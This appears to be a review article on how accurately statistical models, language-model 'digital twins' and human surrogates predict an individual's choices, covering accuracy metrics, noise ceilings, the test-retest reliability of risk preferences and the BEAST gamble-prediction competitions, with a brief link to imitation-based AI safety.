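# How accurately models can predict what a specific person would do

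## What counts as predicting a specific person

Predicting a specific person means stating in advance what one individual, the target person, will choose, answer or do in a given situation. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study versions of this problem. Some fit a formula with a few adjustable numbers to the person's past choices. Others give a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) the transcript of an interview with the person and have it answer new questions in that person's place. The behaviour is usually small in scale, such as a choice between two gambles, an answer on a survey or a move in a game played for a few dollars.

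The problem matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers hope to make an AI system safe by having it do only what a trusted human would do or approve. In this approach, called imitation-based safety, the machine is the imitator and the person it copies is the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, express the aim mathematically. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there should be a limit on how likely it becomes with the imitator acting instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) attributes the safety benefit to such a system trying to produce only the outputs of safe humans, and adds that the system may never exceed the abilities of the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced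 imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and reject all six. Imitation-based safety depends on accurate prediction because an imitator acts on an estimate of what the demonstrator would do, and wherever that estimate is wrong, the demonstrator's good judgement offers no protection.

### Averages, spreads and individuals

Claims to "predict human behaviour" can refer to three targets. A model may predict a group's average choice, for example that 70% of people will say yes. It may predict the spread of choices, meaning how many people will pick each answer. Or it may predict one person's choice, for example that Maria will say no. On a yes/no question, the average determines the spread, since everyone who does not say yes says no. On a rating scale, different spreads can have the same average. The average on a seven-point scale is 4 if everyone chooses 4, but also if half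 the group chooses 1 and the other half chooses 7.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates the targets by treating each answer as the average answer to that question plus the person's own deviation from that average. Shuffling a model's predictions for one question among the people, so that Maria's prediction goes to John and John's to someone else, keeps the average and spread of the predictions the same but removes the match between each person and the prediction made for them. If the model scores as well after the shuffle as before, its predictions carried no information about individuals.

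Most research with language models has aimed to predict groups. *SimBench* (2025), a standard test for simulations of human behaviour, has models predict the distribution of answers in a group. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. They found that 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. A system that learns from one demonstrator needs to predict that particular person. If it predicted the average person perfectly, it could still act against the demonstrator's wishes wherever the demonstrator is unusual.

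### Scores

For questions with a few fixed answers, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. For rating scales, researchers usually give partial credit. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) divide the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Predictions can score high on this measure without using any information about the person. In the 19 studies that Peng and colleagues ran, answers drawn at random scored 0.629. A predictor that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along the scale.

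Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome, so lower is better and one large miss raises it more than several small ones. If a person chooses the second of two gambles in four trials out of five (0.8) and a model predicts 0.6, the squared error is 0.04, or 4 in tables that multiply these errors by 100. Errors for group averages are normally much smaller than errors for individuals because personal peculiarities cancel out in an average, so comparing the two as if they measured the same skill is misleading.

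Log-likelihood applies to models that give a probability for each option. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, averaged over choices. Researchers often reverse the sign, so that lower is better. A model that gave the chosen option a probability of 90% then scores 0.11, one that gave it 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30. The penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.39 with four, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options.

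Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Studies in this field use two kinds. Correlation across people measures how well the predictions for one question track which people answer higher or lower. Correlation across questions measures how well the predictions for one person track which questions that person answers higher or lower. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) computes both, under the names item-level and participant-profile correlation.

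A model can achieve a high correlation across questions without any information about the person. For example, nearly everyone agrees more strongly that children deserve kindness than that taxes are too low, so a model that predicts the average rating for each statement will rank the two correctly for almost every respondent. Correlation across people is calculated separately for each question, so knowing the question's average rating doesn't help.

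Accuracy alone does not show whether a model can tell people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lost control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One model predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, so their accuracy is the same, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control. Correlation across people is also insufficient alone, because a model could rank everyone perfectly and still place them all two points too high, so accuracy and correlation are best read together.

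### Held-out data

A model can repeat an answer it has already been given, so researchers test it on choices, people or tasks that they held out of its training data. The meaning of a good score depends on which of these they held out.

The least demanding test withholds only some of a person's choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 prediction contest that included such a test. The organisers picked 30 people who had each faced 30 problems involving gambles, and withheld each person's choices in five of the problems. Contestants received the person's choices in the other 25 problems and other people's choices in the withheld five, so only the combination of person and problem was new.

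Another kind of test holds out people from the training data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 90% of the participants in a large collection of psychology experiments and tested it on the remaining 10%. The model had learned from many other people doing the same experiments, and it could use each test participant's earlier choices in the session. Its success may come largely from learning how people in general do the task.

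The hardest version holds out whole tasks. Binz and colleagues excluded all studies of logical reasoning from training and then tested the model on one. Peng and colleagues had extensive questionnaire answers from each participant and asked the same participants to take part in entirely new studies. Similarly, an imitator at work would often have plenty of data on its demonstrator but none that covers the situation it faces.

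### Floors and ceilings

A raw accuracy score means little without a lower and an upper benchmark. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that 55% accuracy is impressive for predicting whether a stock will rise or fall but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

For individuals, the lower point is the average-person baseline, which predicts that the target person will do what people on average do in the same situation. In the gambling contest, Plonsky and colleagues computed it from the choices of at least 90 other people in each withheld problem. A model has to beat this baseline before anyone can credit it with useful information about the individual. The baseline requires data on other people in the same situation, so in a new situation someone would have to predict the average as well.

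The upper point is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that people vary from one occasion to the next. It depends on the target person's repeat consistency (psychologists call this test-retest reliability), which is how often, or how closely, the person gives the same answer when asked the same thing again. For rating scales, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, measures repeat consistency as 1 minus the scaled distance between a person's first and second answers.

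Some studies use "noise ceiling" in a looser sense. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tests models that make the same prediction for every participant, and sets the ceiling at the best score a shared prediction could get. This treats differences between people as noise, which is reasonable for a theory of how people in general see faces, but a model of a specific person needs to predict those differences.

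*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the target person's consistency when answering the same questions again. The models matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. This measure adjusts for human inconsistency but not for answers the model could have got right by predicting the majority view, and there can be many of those.

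### A worked example

Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question. Fifty always say yes, ten always say no, and forty have no settled view and in effect toss a coin each time. About 70 people say yes each time. If the researcher asks again, the sixty settled people and half of the other forty give the same answer as before, so repeat consistency is 80%.

| Prediction for each person | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation across people |
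|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 62.5% | 0 |
| "Yes" for a random 70 people, "no" for the rest | 58% | 72.5% | 0 |
| "Yes" for everyone | 70% | 87.5% | 0 |
| The person's own earlier answer | 80% | 100% | 0.52 |
| The person's true tendency (always yes, always no, or 50/50) | 80% | 100% | 0.72 |

Answering "yes" for everyone scores 70%, and 70 divided by 80 is 87.5%. The predictor gets this high score without any information about the 100 individuals, and it is always wrong about the ten who firmly hold the minority view. Correlation across people reveals the problem, because predictions that never vary cannot distinguish those who say yes from those who say no. Strictly speaking, the correlation is undefined in such cases, and Peng and colleagues set it to 0.

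The random 70/30 predictor reproduces the spread of the group but is 12 points less accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone. Scoring by accuracy rewards under-dispersion, a fault in which predictions vary less across people than the people themselves do. Predicting "yes" for everyone is the extreme case.

Even knowing each person's true tendency gives a correlation of only 0.72, because nobody can foresee the coin tosses. In general, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, which here is the correlation of 0.52 between people's first and second answers. *SCRIBE* (2026) applies this rule to human ratings. Scores based on probabilities also separate the two kinds of predictor. Giving everyone a 70% chance of yes produces a mean squared error of 0.21 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while using each person's true tendency lowers these to 0.10 and 0.28.

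One remedy is to measure how much a model improves on a naive rule. Fudenberg and colleagues define a model's completeness as its reduction in error relative to such a rule, divided by the largest reduction achievable. With the average-person baseline as the naive rule, predicting "yes" for everyone has a completeness of zero, and a model with 75% accuracy has a completeness of 50%, although its normalised accuracy is almost 94%. Completeness depends heavily on the choice of naive rule. If the rule were a coin toss, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 67% complete.

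Repeat consistency is also an imperfect stand-in for the noise ceiling, because a person's earlier answer is partly due to chance. In a different group of 100 people, about 76 might lean towards yes and 24 towards no, with each giving their usual answer 88.7% of the time. The group would again say yes 70% of the time and repeat its answers 80% of the time. But a predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would now be correct 88.7% of the time. Dividing that by the 80% repeat rate gives a normalised accuracy of 111%.

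Real results can closely resemble the example. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews work on digital twins, which are language models that receive extensive data on one real person and answer as that person would. In one study the twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of how consistently participants repeated their own answers. On new material, twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.20 with their human counterparts' answers.

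## How often people repeat their own choices, and how well others predict them

### Repeating the same gamble

Several experiments have measured how consistently people choose by showing them the same pairs of gambles more than once. Someone choosing at random would match their earlier choice 50% of the time. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) had participants work through one set of gambles five times to test whether their choices would become more consistent with practice. They made the same choice as in the previous round 89.8% of the time, and their consistency generally rose over the five rounds.

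Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, used similar gambles, with outcomes between a loss of £1 and a gain of £5. They played out one of each person's choices for real money, so participants had a reason to choose what they preferred. In the first experiment, 155 people faced 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Across all comparisons between rounds, they made the same choice 80.7% of the time. Hey compared only neighbouring rounds, which may explain part of the gap. In the second experiment, 28 people faced 72 other pairs twelve times, spread over three days in one week, and repeated 76.0% of their choices. Glöckner and Pachur (2012) used some of the same gambles, repeated them once, and found 79%.

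Spicer and colleagues suspected that people might change their choices because different gambles had come just before, so they kept the order the same in some rounds and changed it in others. Changing the order made no difference. Choices were more consistent when one gamble had a clearly higher expected value (its average payoff, weighted by probability) and less consistent when more rounds separated the two choices.

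People also became more consistent with practice, though not because they got better at the task. As the first experiment went on, most participants chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often, and increasingly chose whichever gamble was less likely to pay its lowest outcome. Some of the inconsistency was therefore a gradual shift in one direction, which a model could in principle learn to predict.

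### Whether differences between people last

People can repeat their own choices often without differing from one another in stable ways. Suppose everyone has an independent 90% chance of choosing the safer of two gambles each time. Each person would repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but people's choices would differ only by chance. The average-person baseline would be right 90% of the time, which is the noise ceiling, so a personal model could not improve on it.

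To find out whether differences between people last, psychologists test a group twice and correlate the two sets of scores. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months. The average correlation between sessions was 0.68 for questionnaires about attitudes to risk, 0.65 for reports of risky activities such as smoking and gambling, and only 0.46 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. The highest expected correlation between predictions and scores is the square root of the retest correlation, so even a perfect model of each person's lasting tendencies would reach only about 0.68 on a typical behavioural task.

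Measures of self-control show a similar divide. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, retested 150 people on 37 cognitive tasks and 23 questionnaires after an average of 115 days. The questionnaires gave stable scores, but the tasks did not, because people differed less from one another on the tasks and the same amount of random variation therefore changed their ranking more.

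Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of evidence in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combining data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. They fitted a model that separates random error, which lowers the correlation between two tests however close together they are, from real change, which builds up over time. They estimated reliability at 0.61 for questionnaires about attitudes, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The tasks were the least reliable even though most of them combined many choices, while most of the questionnaire measures used a single question. Reliability for reported activities ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

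Group results can also stay stable while individuals change. *Measuring the time stability of Prospect Theory preferences* retested 86 people after a month and found that the group's attitudes to gains, losses and probabilities had barely changed, but a third of the individuals had changed significantly.

A person's score on one task also poorly predicts their behaviour on another. In Frey and colleagues' data, the behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the attitude questionnaires. Random error can't explain all of this, because two tasks with reliabilities of 0.46 could still have a correlation of up to 0.46. When Frey and colleagues corrected for unreliability, the correlations rose but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. Data on how someone plays one gambling game would therefore do little to help a model predict how they play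 another.

### From repeated choices to a noise ceiling

Repeat consistency bounds the noise ceiling but does not determine it exactly. Suppose a person facing a particular pair of gambles picks their usual option with probability *p*, independently each time. They will make the same choice twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best possible predictor always names the usual option and is right with probability *p*.

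In practice *p* varies between people and between gambles. The average repeat rate does not show how it varies, so it gives only a range for the ceiling. The ceiling is lowest, and equal to repeat consistency (*r*), if some choices are always repeated and the rest are 50/50. It is highest, at (1 + √(2*r* − 1))/2, if *p* is the same for every choice.

| Experiment | Repeat consistency | Range for the noise ceiling |
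|---|---|---|
| Hey, neighbouring rounds | 89.8% | 89.8–94.6% |
| Spicer and colleagues, one session | 80.7% | 80.7–89.2% |
| Spicer and colleagues, three days in a week | 76.0% | 76.0–86.1% |

These ranges assume that people's tendencies stay the same between rounds. If people change their minds, the estimated ceiling on prediction accuracy is too low. For example, someone might firmly support a tax on Monday, read about its effects on Wednesday and firmly oppose it on Friday. Their repeat consistency is zero, but a predictor who knew what they had read might have been right both times. The change limits accuracy only for a predictor that has nothing newer than Monday's answer.

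Retesting people sooner leaves less time for real change, but they may remember and repeat their first answers, which makes the ceiling too high. Both problems could affect the two-week retest that Park and colleagues used to normalise the accuracy of their simulated people. Researchers cannot tell how much each contributes from only two sessions, but several sessions at different intervals would at least show how quickly consistency falls.

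### Completeness

Most experiments never ask anyone the same question twice. For such data, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable score with a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each question. Given enough answers per question, no theory that uses only the question can have a lower squared error. They use the table's error as the limit when calculating completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that a theory captures.

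In one of their datasets, 179 students stated the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicted each lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, reduced the error to 67.38, and the lookup table reduced it to 65.58. The theory was therefore 95% complete, because it achieved 36.43 points of the lookup table's 38.23-point improvement over the naive rule.

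The remaining error was almost two-thirds of the naive error, because a single prediction for everybody misses the differences between people, which this kind of completeness counts as noise. In a further test, Fudenberg and colleagues used answers to five lotteries to sort people into three groups, then made separate predictions for each group on the other 45 lotteries. The lookup table's error fell to 55.45. The second test used fewer people and lotteries, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that even a crude division into types can make some of the apparent noise predictable. A lookup table for one person would require that person to answer each question many times.

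A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends reporting completeness together with restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores the whole range of predictions a theory generates, not only those of its best-fitting version, so a theory with many badly fitting versions scores lower. This is closer to predicting a new person, because nobody yet knows which version will fit them.

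### Relatives predicting a patient's wishes

When patients cannot communicate, doctors often ask a relative or another representative, called a surrogate, to make the decision the patient would have made. Surrogates' accuracy provides a human benchmark for predicting one person's choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers about treatment near the end of life. The studies covered 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

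Agreement is similar in research on dementia and other conditions that impair thinking. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71%, with half the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. Two small studies in that review suggest that discussion may improve surrogates' accuracy, but they are weak evidence against the pooled result of the 2006 review. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team.

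On a yes/no question, surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than chance, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. But wherever more than 68% of patients want the same thing, assuming that each patient wants what most patients want is more accurate. Surrogates can therefore know the patient well and still predict no better than a survey of strangers.

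Annette Rid and David Wendler built on this possibility in 2014 with a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* argues that such a model might well be more accurate than most next of kin, provided the patient's preferences are not too unusual.

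A personalised predictor would be a language model trained on the patient's own digital records, with the aim of working for unusual patients too. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records contain evidence about the patient's wishes, people can examine it directly, with more context than the model preserves. If they contain none, the model's answers will at best reflect what similar people want, while seeming specific to the patient. Researchers could test whether the personal data improves predictions by comparing the personalised model with the group-based one on patients whose wishes are unusual.

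Tests of language models on this task are at an early stage. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In two of the experiments, GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20. Synthetic patients don't fall ill or change their minds, so high accuracy on this test would not show that a model can predict real patients' choices. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

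### People predicting themselves

Patients who write down which treatments they would want are predicting their own future choices. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which most patients' wishes stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. The 30% is a share of patients, and a patient who changes one wish out of ten is still 90% consistent. Dividing the surrogates' 68% accuracy by 70% therefore would not give a normalised accuracy.

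These changes also affect how to interpret the surrogate studies, which score predictions against the patient's present answers to hypothetical scenarios. Those answers may differ from what the patient would choose when ill. A daughter who correctly predicts that her father will accept a ventilator once he is ill gets a lower score if he says today that he would refuse one.

In other areas, people's descriptions of themselves contain some information that laboratory tasks miss. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.13 between attitude questionnaires and reported risky activities, compared with 0.03 between behavioural tasks and those activities. People reported both their attitudes and their activities, so a distorted self-image could produce some of the agreement. But Frey and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5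 with reports from other people, compared with only about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. People therefore seem to know something about themselves, although a correlation of 0.13 is far too weak to predict what one person will do.

### Patterns inside apparent noise

Repeating a question shows how often a person's answer changes, but not why. The person may like both options equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, examined this idea by showing 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each and letting them pay to avoid or postpone a choice. Indifferent people aren't making a mistake when they switch between options, and a model imitating them would lose accuracy for picking the other option even though they like it just as much.

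The answer may also depend on something nobody has measured. Fudenberg and colleagues studied people trying to write random-looking sequences of eight coin tosses. After cleaning the data, they had 21,975 sequences and tried to predict the last toss in each from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50% chance produces a mean squared error of 0.25. The better of two existing theories about how people misjudge randomness reduced this only to 0.2492. A lookup table with a row for each of the 128 possible openings reached 0.2441, so the theory achieved just 14% of the achievable improvement. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven tosses achieved 59%.

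The improvement was small in absolute terms, and most of the variation remained unpredictable from the earlier tosses. But the lookup table did not use the writer's identity or typing speed, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that unmeasured features such as speed might improve the predictions further. A test that compared only the eighth toss in two of a person's sequences would have missed even this pattern. If someone wrote heads after a run of tails and tails after a run of heads, the test would count the change as inconsistent, although the person followed the same rule both times.

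## Competitions to predict the average choice

Researchers who test a theory on data they already have can adjust the theory, often without noticing, until it fits. Choice prediction competitions guard against this. The organisers publish the results of some experiments, along with a baseline model, and invite anyone to build a better one. They then run a new experiment and keep its results secret until the deadline for entries has passed, so that they test every model on choices its builders have never seen.

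Competitions can also bring in new ideas. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a research community may study one class of problems for decades using a narrow set of assumptions, even when other assumptions would predict better. In research on risky choice, for example, most of the leading models were variants of prospect theory.

*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition held in 2015, and Plonsky and colleagues describe its larger 2018 successor. In the 2015 competition and the first track of the 2018 one, entrants had to predict the average choice in each problem.

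### The experiments

In each problem, the participants, mostly students at two Israeli universities, read descriptions of two options and chose between them 25 times. They made the first five choices without learning the outcomes. After each later choice, they saw what both options had paid. Each person faced 30 problems, or 750 choices in total, and received the payoff from one randomly selected choice in real money.

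The organisers of the 2015 contest first checked that 14 known anomalies of choice all appear in this one set-up. In most of them, people regularly fail to choose the option with the higher expected value. One is the Allais paradox. Participants chose an 80% chance of 4 shekels over a certain 3 shekels 42% of the time. When both chances of winning were a quarter as large (a 20% chance of 4 or a 25% chance of 3), they chose the larger prize 61% of the time. Someone who weighs payoffs by their probabilities would choose the same way in both cases. Another anomaly is the Ellsberg paradox, a dislike of unknown odds. Participants preferred a 50% chance of 10 shekels to an unknown chance of 10 shekels 63% of the time.

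Experience weakened or reversed many of the anomalies. Over the 20 later trials, the gap in the Allais problems nearly closed, with rates of 60% and 62%. In another problem, participants could lose 1 shekel for certain or take a 5% chance of losing 20. They took the gamble 48% of the time at first and 64% in the last five trials, after seeing that they usually lost nothing. Entrants therefore had to predict how the average would change as well as where it would start, so each model made five predictions per problem, one for each block of five trials.

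The 2015 contest used 150 problems. Thirty demonstrated the anomalies, and a computer generated the other 120 at random. The organisers held out 60 of those 120 for the test. The 2018 contest added 60 random problems for training and 60 for testing. Together the two contests cover 270 problems, 926 people and 694,500 choices.

### How BEAST works

The organisers' baseline in 2015 was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model of choice between gambles. It simulates a large number of imaginary people, called agents, and predicts the average of their choices. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes a version with 4,000 agents. An agent chooses option A over option B if

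(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0

The first bracket compares the agent's best estimates of the two expected values. These estimates are exact when the problem states the probabilities. The second bracket compares the averages of a mental sample, in which the agent imagines one, two or three outcomes for each option. The last term, e, is random noise, normally distributed with a mean of zero. It is zero when one option is plainly better than the other.

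For each imagined outcome, the agent uses one of four sampling tools. The table shows how each one works for a choice between 30 shekels for certain (option A) and a gamble with an equal chance of winning 50 or losing 1 (option B).

| Tool | How the agent imagines the payoffs | Possible results for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Draws from the true probabilities or, after feedback, recalls a random earlier trial | 30 and 50, or 30 and −1 |
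| Uniform | Treats all possible payoffs as equally likely | 30 and 50, or 30 and −1 |
| Contingent pessimism | Takes the worst payoff of each option, under certain conditions | 30 and −1 |
| Sign | Draws as in the unbiased tool, but turns every gain into the full payoff range (here 51) and every loss into minus that amount | 51 and 51, or 51 and −51 |

The unbiased tool favours whichever option turns out better more often, which reduces the chance of immediate regret. The uniform tool gives rare payoffs too much weight. Pessimism applies only if the best possible payoff is a gain and the two worst payoffs are clearly different, as 30 and −1 are. Otherwise the agent draws as in the uniform tool. The sign tool treats all gains as equal and all losses as equal.

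An agent is equally likely to use each of the three biased tools, and uses them less as it gains experience. After *t* trials with feedback, the chance of using one of the three is β/(β + 1 + *t*^θ), where β and θ differ between agents. For an agent with β = 2 and θ = 0.5, this chance falls from 67% before any feedback to 50% after one trial and 27% after nineteen.

When the problem does not state the gamble's probabilities, the agent estimates its expected value. Suppose option A is a 10% chance of 10 shekels and option B is an unknown chance of 10 shekels. A is worth 1 on average, and B would be worth 5 if both of its outcomes were equally likely. The agent takes the midpoint of these values, 3, and then shifts it slightly towards B's worst payoff, 0. With a weight of 5% on the worst payoff, the estimate is 2.85, well above the value of A. Participants did choose the unknown gamble in 82%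 of the first five trials. Each later outcome moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards what the gamble paid.

### One gamble worked through

Erev and colleagues give an example with the gamble from the table. Its expected value is 24.5, so the sure 30 starts with an advantage of 5.5. The agent imagines three outcomes. In two of them the gamble pays 50, and in the third it loses 1, for an average of 33. The sure option always pays 30, so the gamble is ahead by 3 in this mental sample. If the noise is −2, the total is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the agent takes the sure 30.

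The same agent may choose differently on the next trial. If the gamble pays 50 in all three imagined outcomes, the sample favours it by 20, which outweighs the 5.5. With β = 2 and no noise, an agent takes the gamble before feedback 28% of the time if they imagine one outcome, 14% if they imagine two and 6% if they imagine three. The rate falls because larger samples are less often misleading. If the three kinds of agent are equally common, the predicted average is 16%. If θ = 0.5, this average rises to 24% after nineteen trials with feedback in which the gamble wins half the time, mainly because the agents use pessimism less.

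Real participants took this gamble 23% of the time in the first five trials and between 33% and 40% in the later blocks. The simplified calculation gets the direction of the change right but predicts too few gambles. The full model adds noise and varies β and θ between agents.

BEAST has six adjustable numbers, which set the upper limits for the agents' noise, sample size and other properties. The organisers chose the values that best fitted 450 average choice rates (five blocks in each of 90 problems) while reproducing all 14 anomalies. They admit that they designed some details of the tools after seeing the results, so only the test on new problems could show whether those details generalised.

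### The 2015 results

Twenty-five teams entered models. BEAST's mean squared error was 0.0073 on the problems used to fit it and 0.0098 on the test problems. The winning model, by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, had an error of 0.0089 on the test problems. It was a version of BEAST with the added assumption that people dislike complicated gambles when the payoffs range widely and like them when the range is narrow. The twelve highest-ranked models were all versions of BEAST. Twelve of the other entries did not do significantly worse than the winner, so a different set of test problems might have changed the ranking.

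Seven teams relied mainly on machine learning or similar statistical methods, and four of their models finished in the last four places. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes an entry that combined machine learning with behavioural theory. The entry finished 14th, behind versions of BEAST but ahead of every learning model that used no behavioural theory.

The organisers then tried a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given only the numbers that define each problem, such as payoffs and probabilities, it would have come last in the contest. When they gave it 13 features that expressed the psychological ideas in BEAST, its error equalled BEAST's. One such feature might be how often one gamble pays more than the other. The algorithm could not learn such features from only 90 problems, but it could combine them well once the organisers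 supplied them.

### The 2018 contest

The organisers of the 2018 contest offered two baselines for the first track. One was a revised version of BEAST, and the other was Psychological Forest, a random forest that used psychological features and BEAST's prediction. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted models. Teams had to submit working code before the organisers revealed the 60 test problems, so nobody could adjust a model to them.

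David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and three colleagues won with a mean squared error of 0.00569, a typical miss of about 7.5 percentage points. They kept the inputs of Psychological Forest but replaced its algorithm with gradient boosting, which also uses many small decision trees but trains each new tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. Their model used 978 trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the trees mostly made small corrections to the theory.

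A purely behavioural model came second with an error of 0.00589. It weighted the expected values and the mental sample differently depending on whether people had feedback and whether they could lose money. The gap between first and second place was well within chance variation. The only entry without behavioural theory finished 16th, significantly behind the winner.

All seven entries that combined machine learning with theory used the predictions of BEAST or a close variant. Plonsky and colleagues tested whether the theory was needed by retraining the winner and Psychological Forest with parts removed. Removing either BEAST's prediction or the separate psychological features made both models do worse.

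BEAST's developers also compared it with older theories on problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, the setting those theories were designed for. BEAST's error was 0.0100. Cumulative prospect theory, in a version that allows for random choice, had an error of 0.0198, even though the developers had fitted it specifically to such problems. Because they ran this comparison themselves, the better evidence for BEAST is that rival teams, who were free to use any theory, kept building on it.

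Plonsky and colleagues also applied the approach outside gambling, to 240 simple two-player games from an earlier pair of contests, with mixed success. Their hybrid model predicted the first players' choices with an error of 0.00693, lower than the original winner's 0.00735. For the second players' choices, it would have tied for fifth place, behind models that used behavioural ideas it lacked.

### Equivalent number of observations

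Squared errors such as 0.00569 are hard to judge by themselves, so the organisers converted them into an equivalent number of observations, or ENO. A model's ENO is the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to observe in a problem before their average predicted the next person's choice as well as the model does. In 2018, the winner had an ENO of 23.7, the second-placed model 22.7, the revised version of BEAST 18.5, and the entry without theory 15.2.

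Suppose people's choice rates in a problem vary around the true average with variance *v*. If a researcher predicts the next person's choice rate from the average of *n* others, the expected squared error is *v* + *v*/*n*. The *v* comes from the next person's difference from the true average, and the *v*/*n* comes from estimating that average from only *n* people. A model whose squared error in predicting the true average is *m* has an expected squared error of *v* + *m* for the next person. The two expected errors are equal when *n* = *v*/*m*, and this value of *n* is the model's ENO.

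The figures from the 2018 contest imply that *v* is about 0.11 and that *m* is about 0.0047 for the winner. The reported error of 0.00569 is slightly higher because it compares the model with the average of only about 120 people per problem, which differs slightly from the true average. A model that predicted the true average perfectly would have an infinite ENO, but its error for the next person would still be about 0.11.

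### Larger datasets

A contest with 210 training problems favours models that start with some knowledge of human behaviour, but theory might matter less with more data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues examined this in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) using neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights.

They generated roughly 100,000 new problems of the 2015 kind and 85,000 of the 2018 kind, and calculated BEAST's prediction for each. They trained networks to reproduce these predictions, then continued training in very small steps on real human choices. The first stage gives the network what they call a cognitive model prior, meaning that it starts with BEAST's predictions and then learns where people's choices differ from them.

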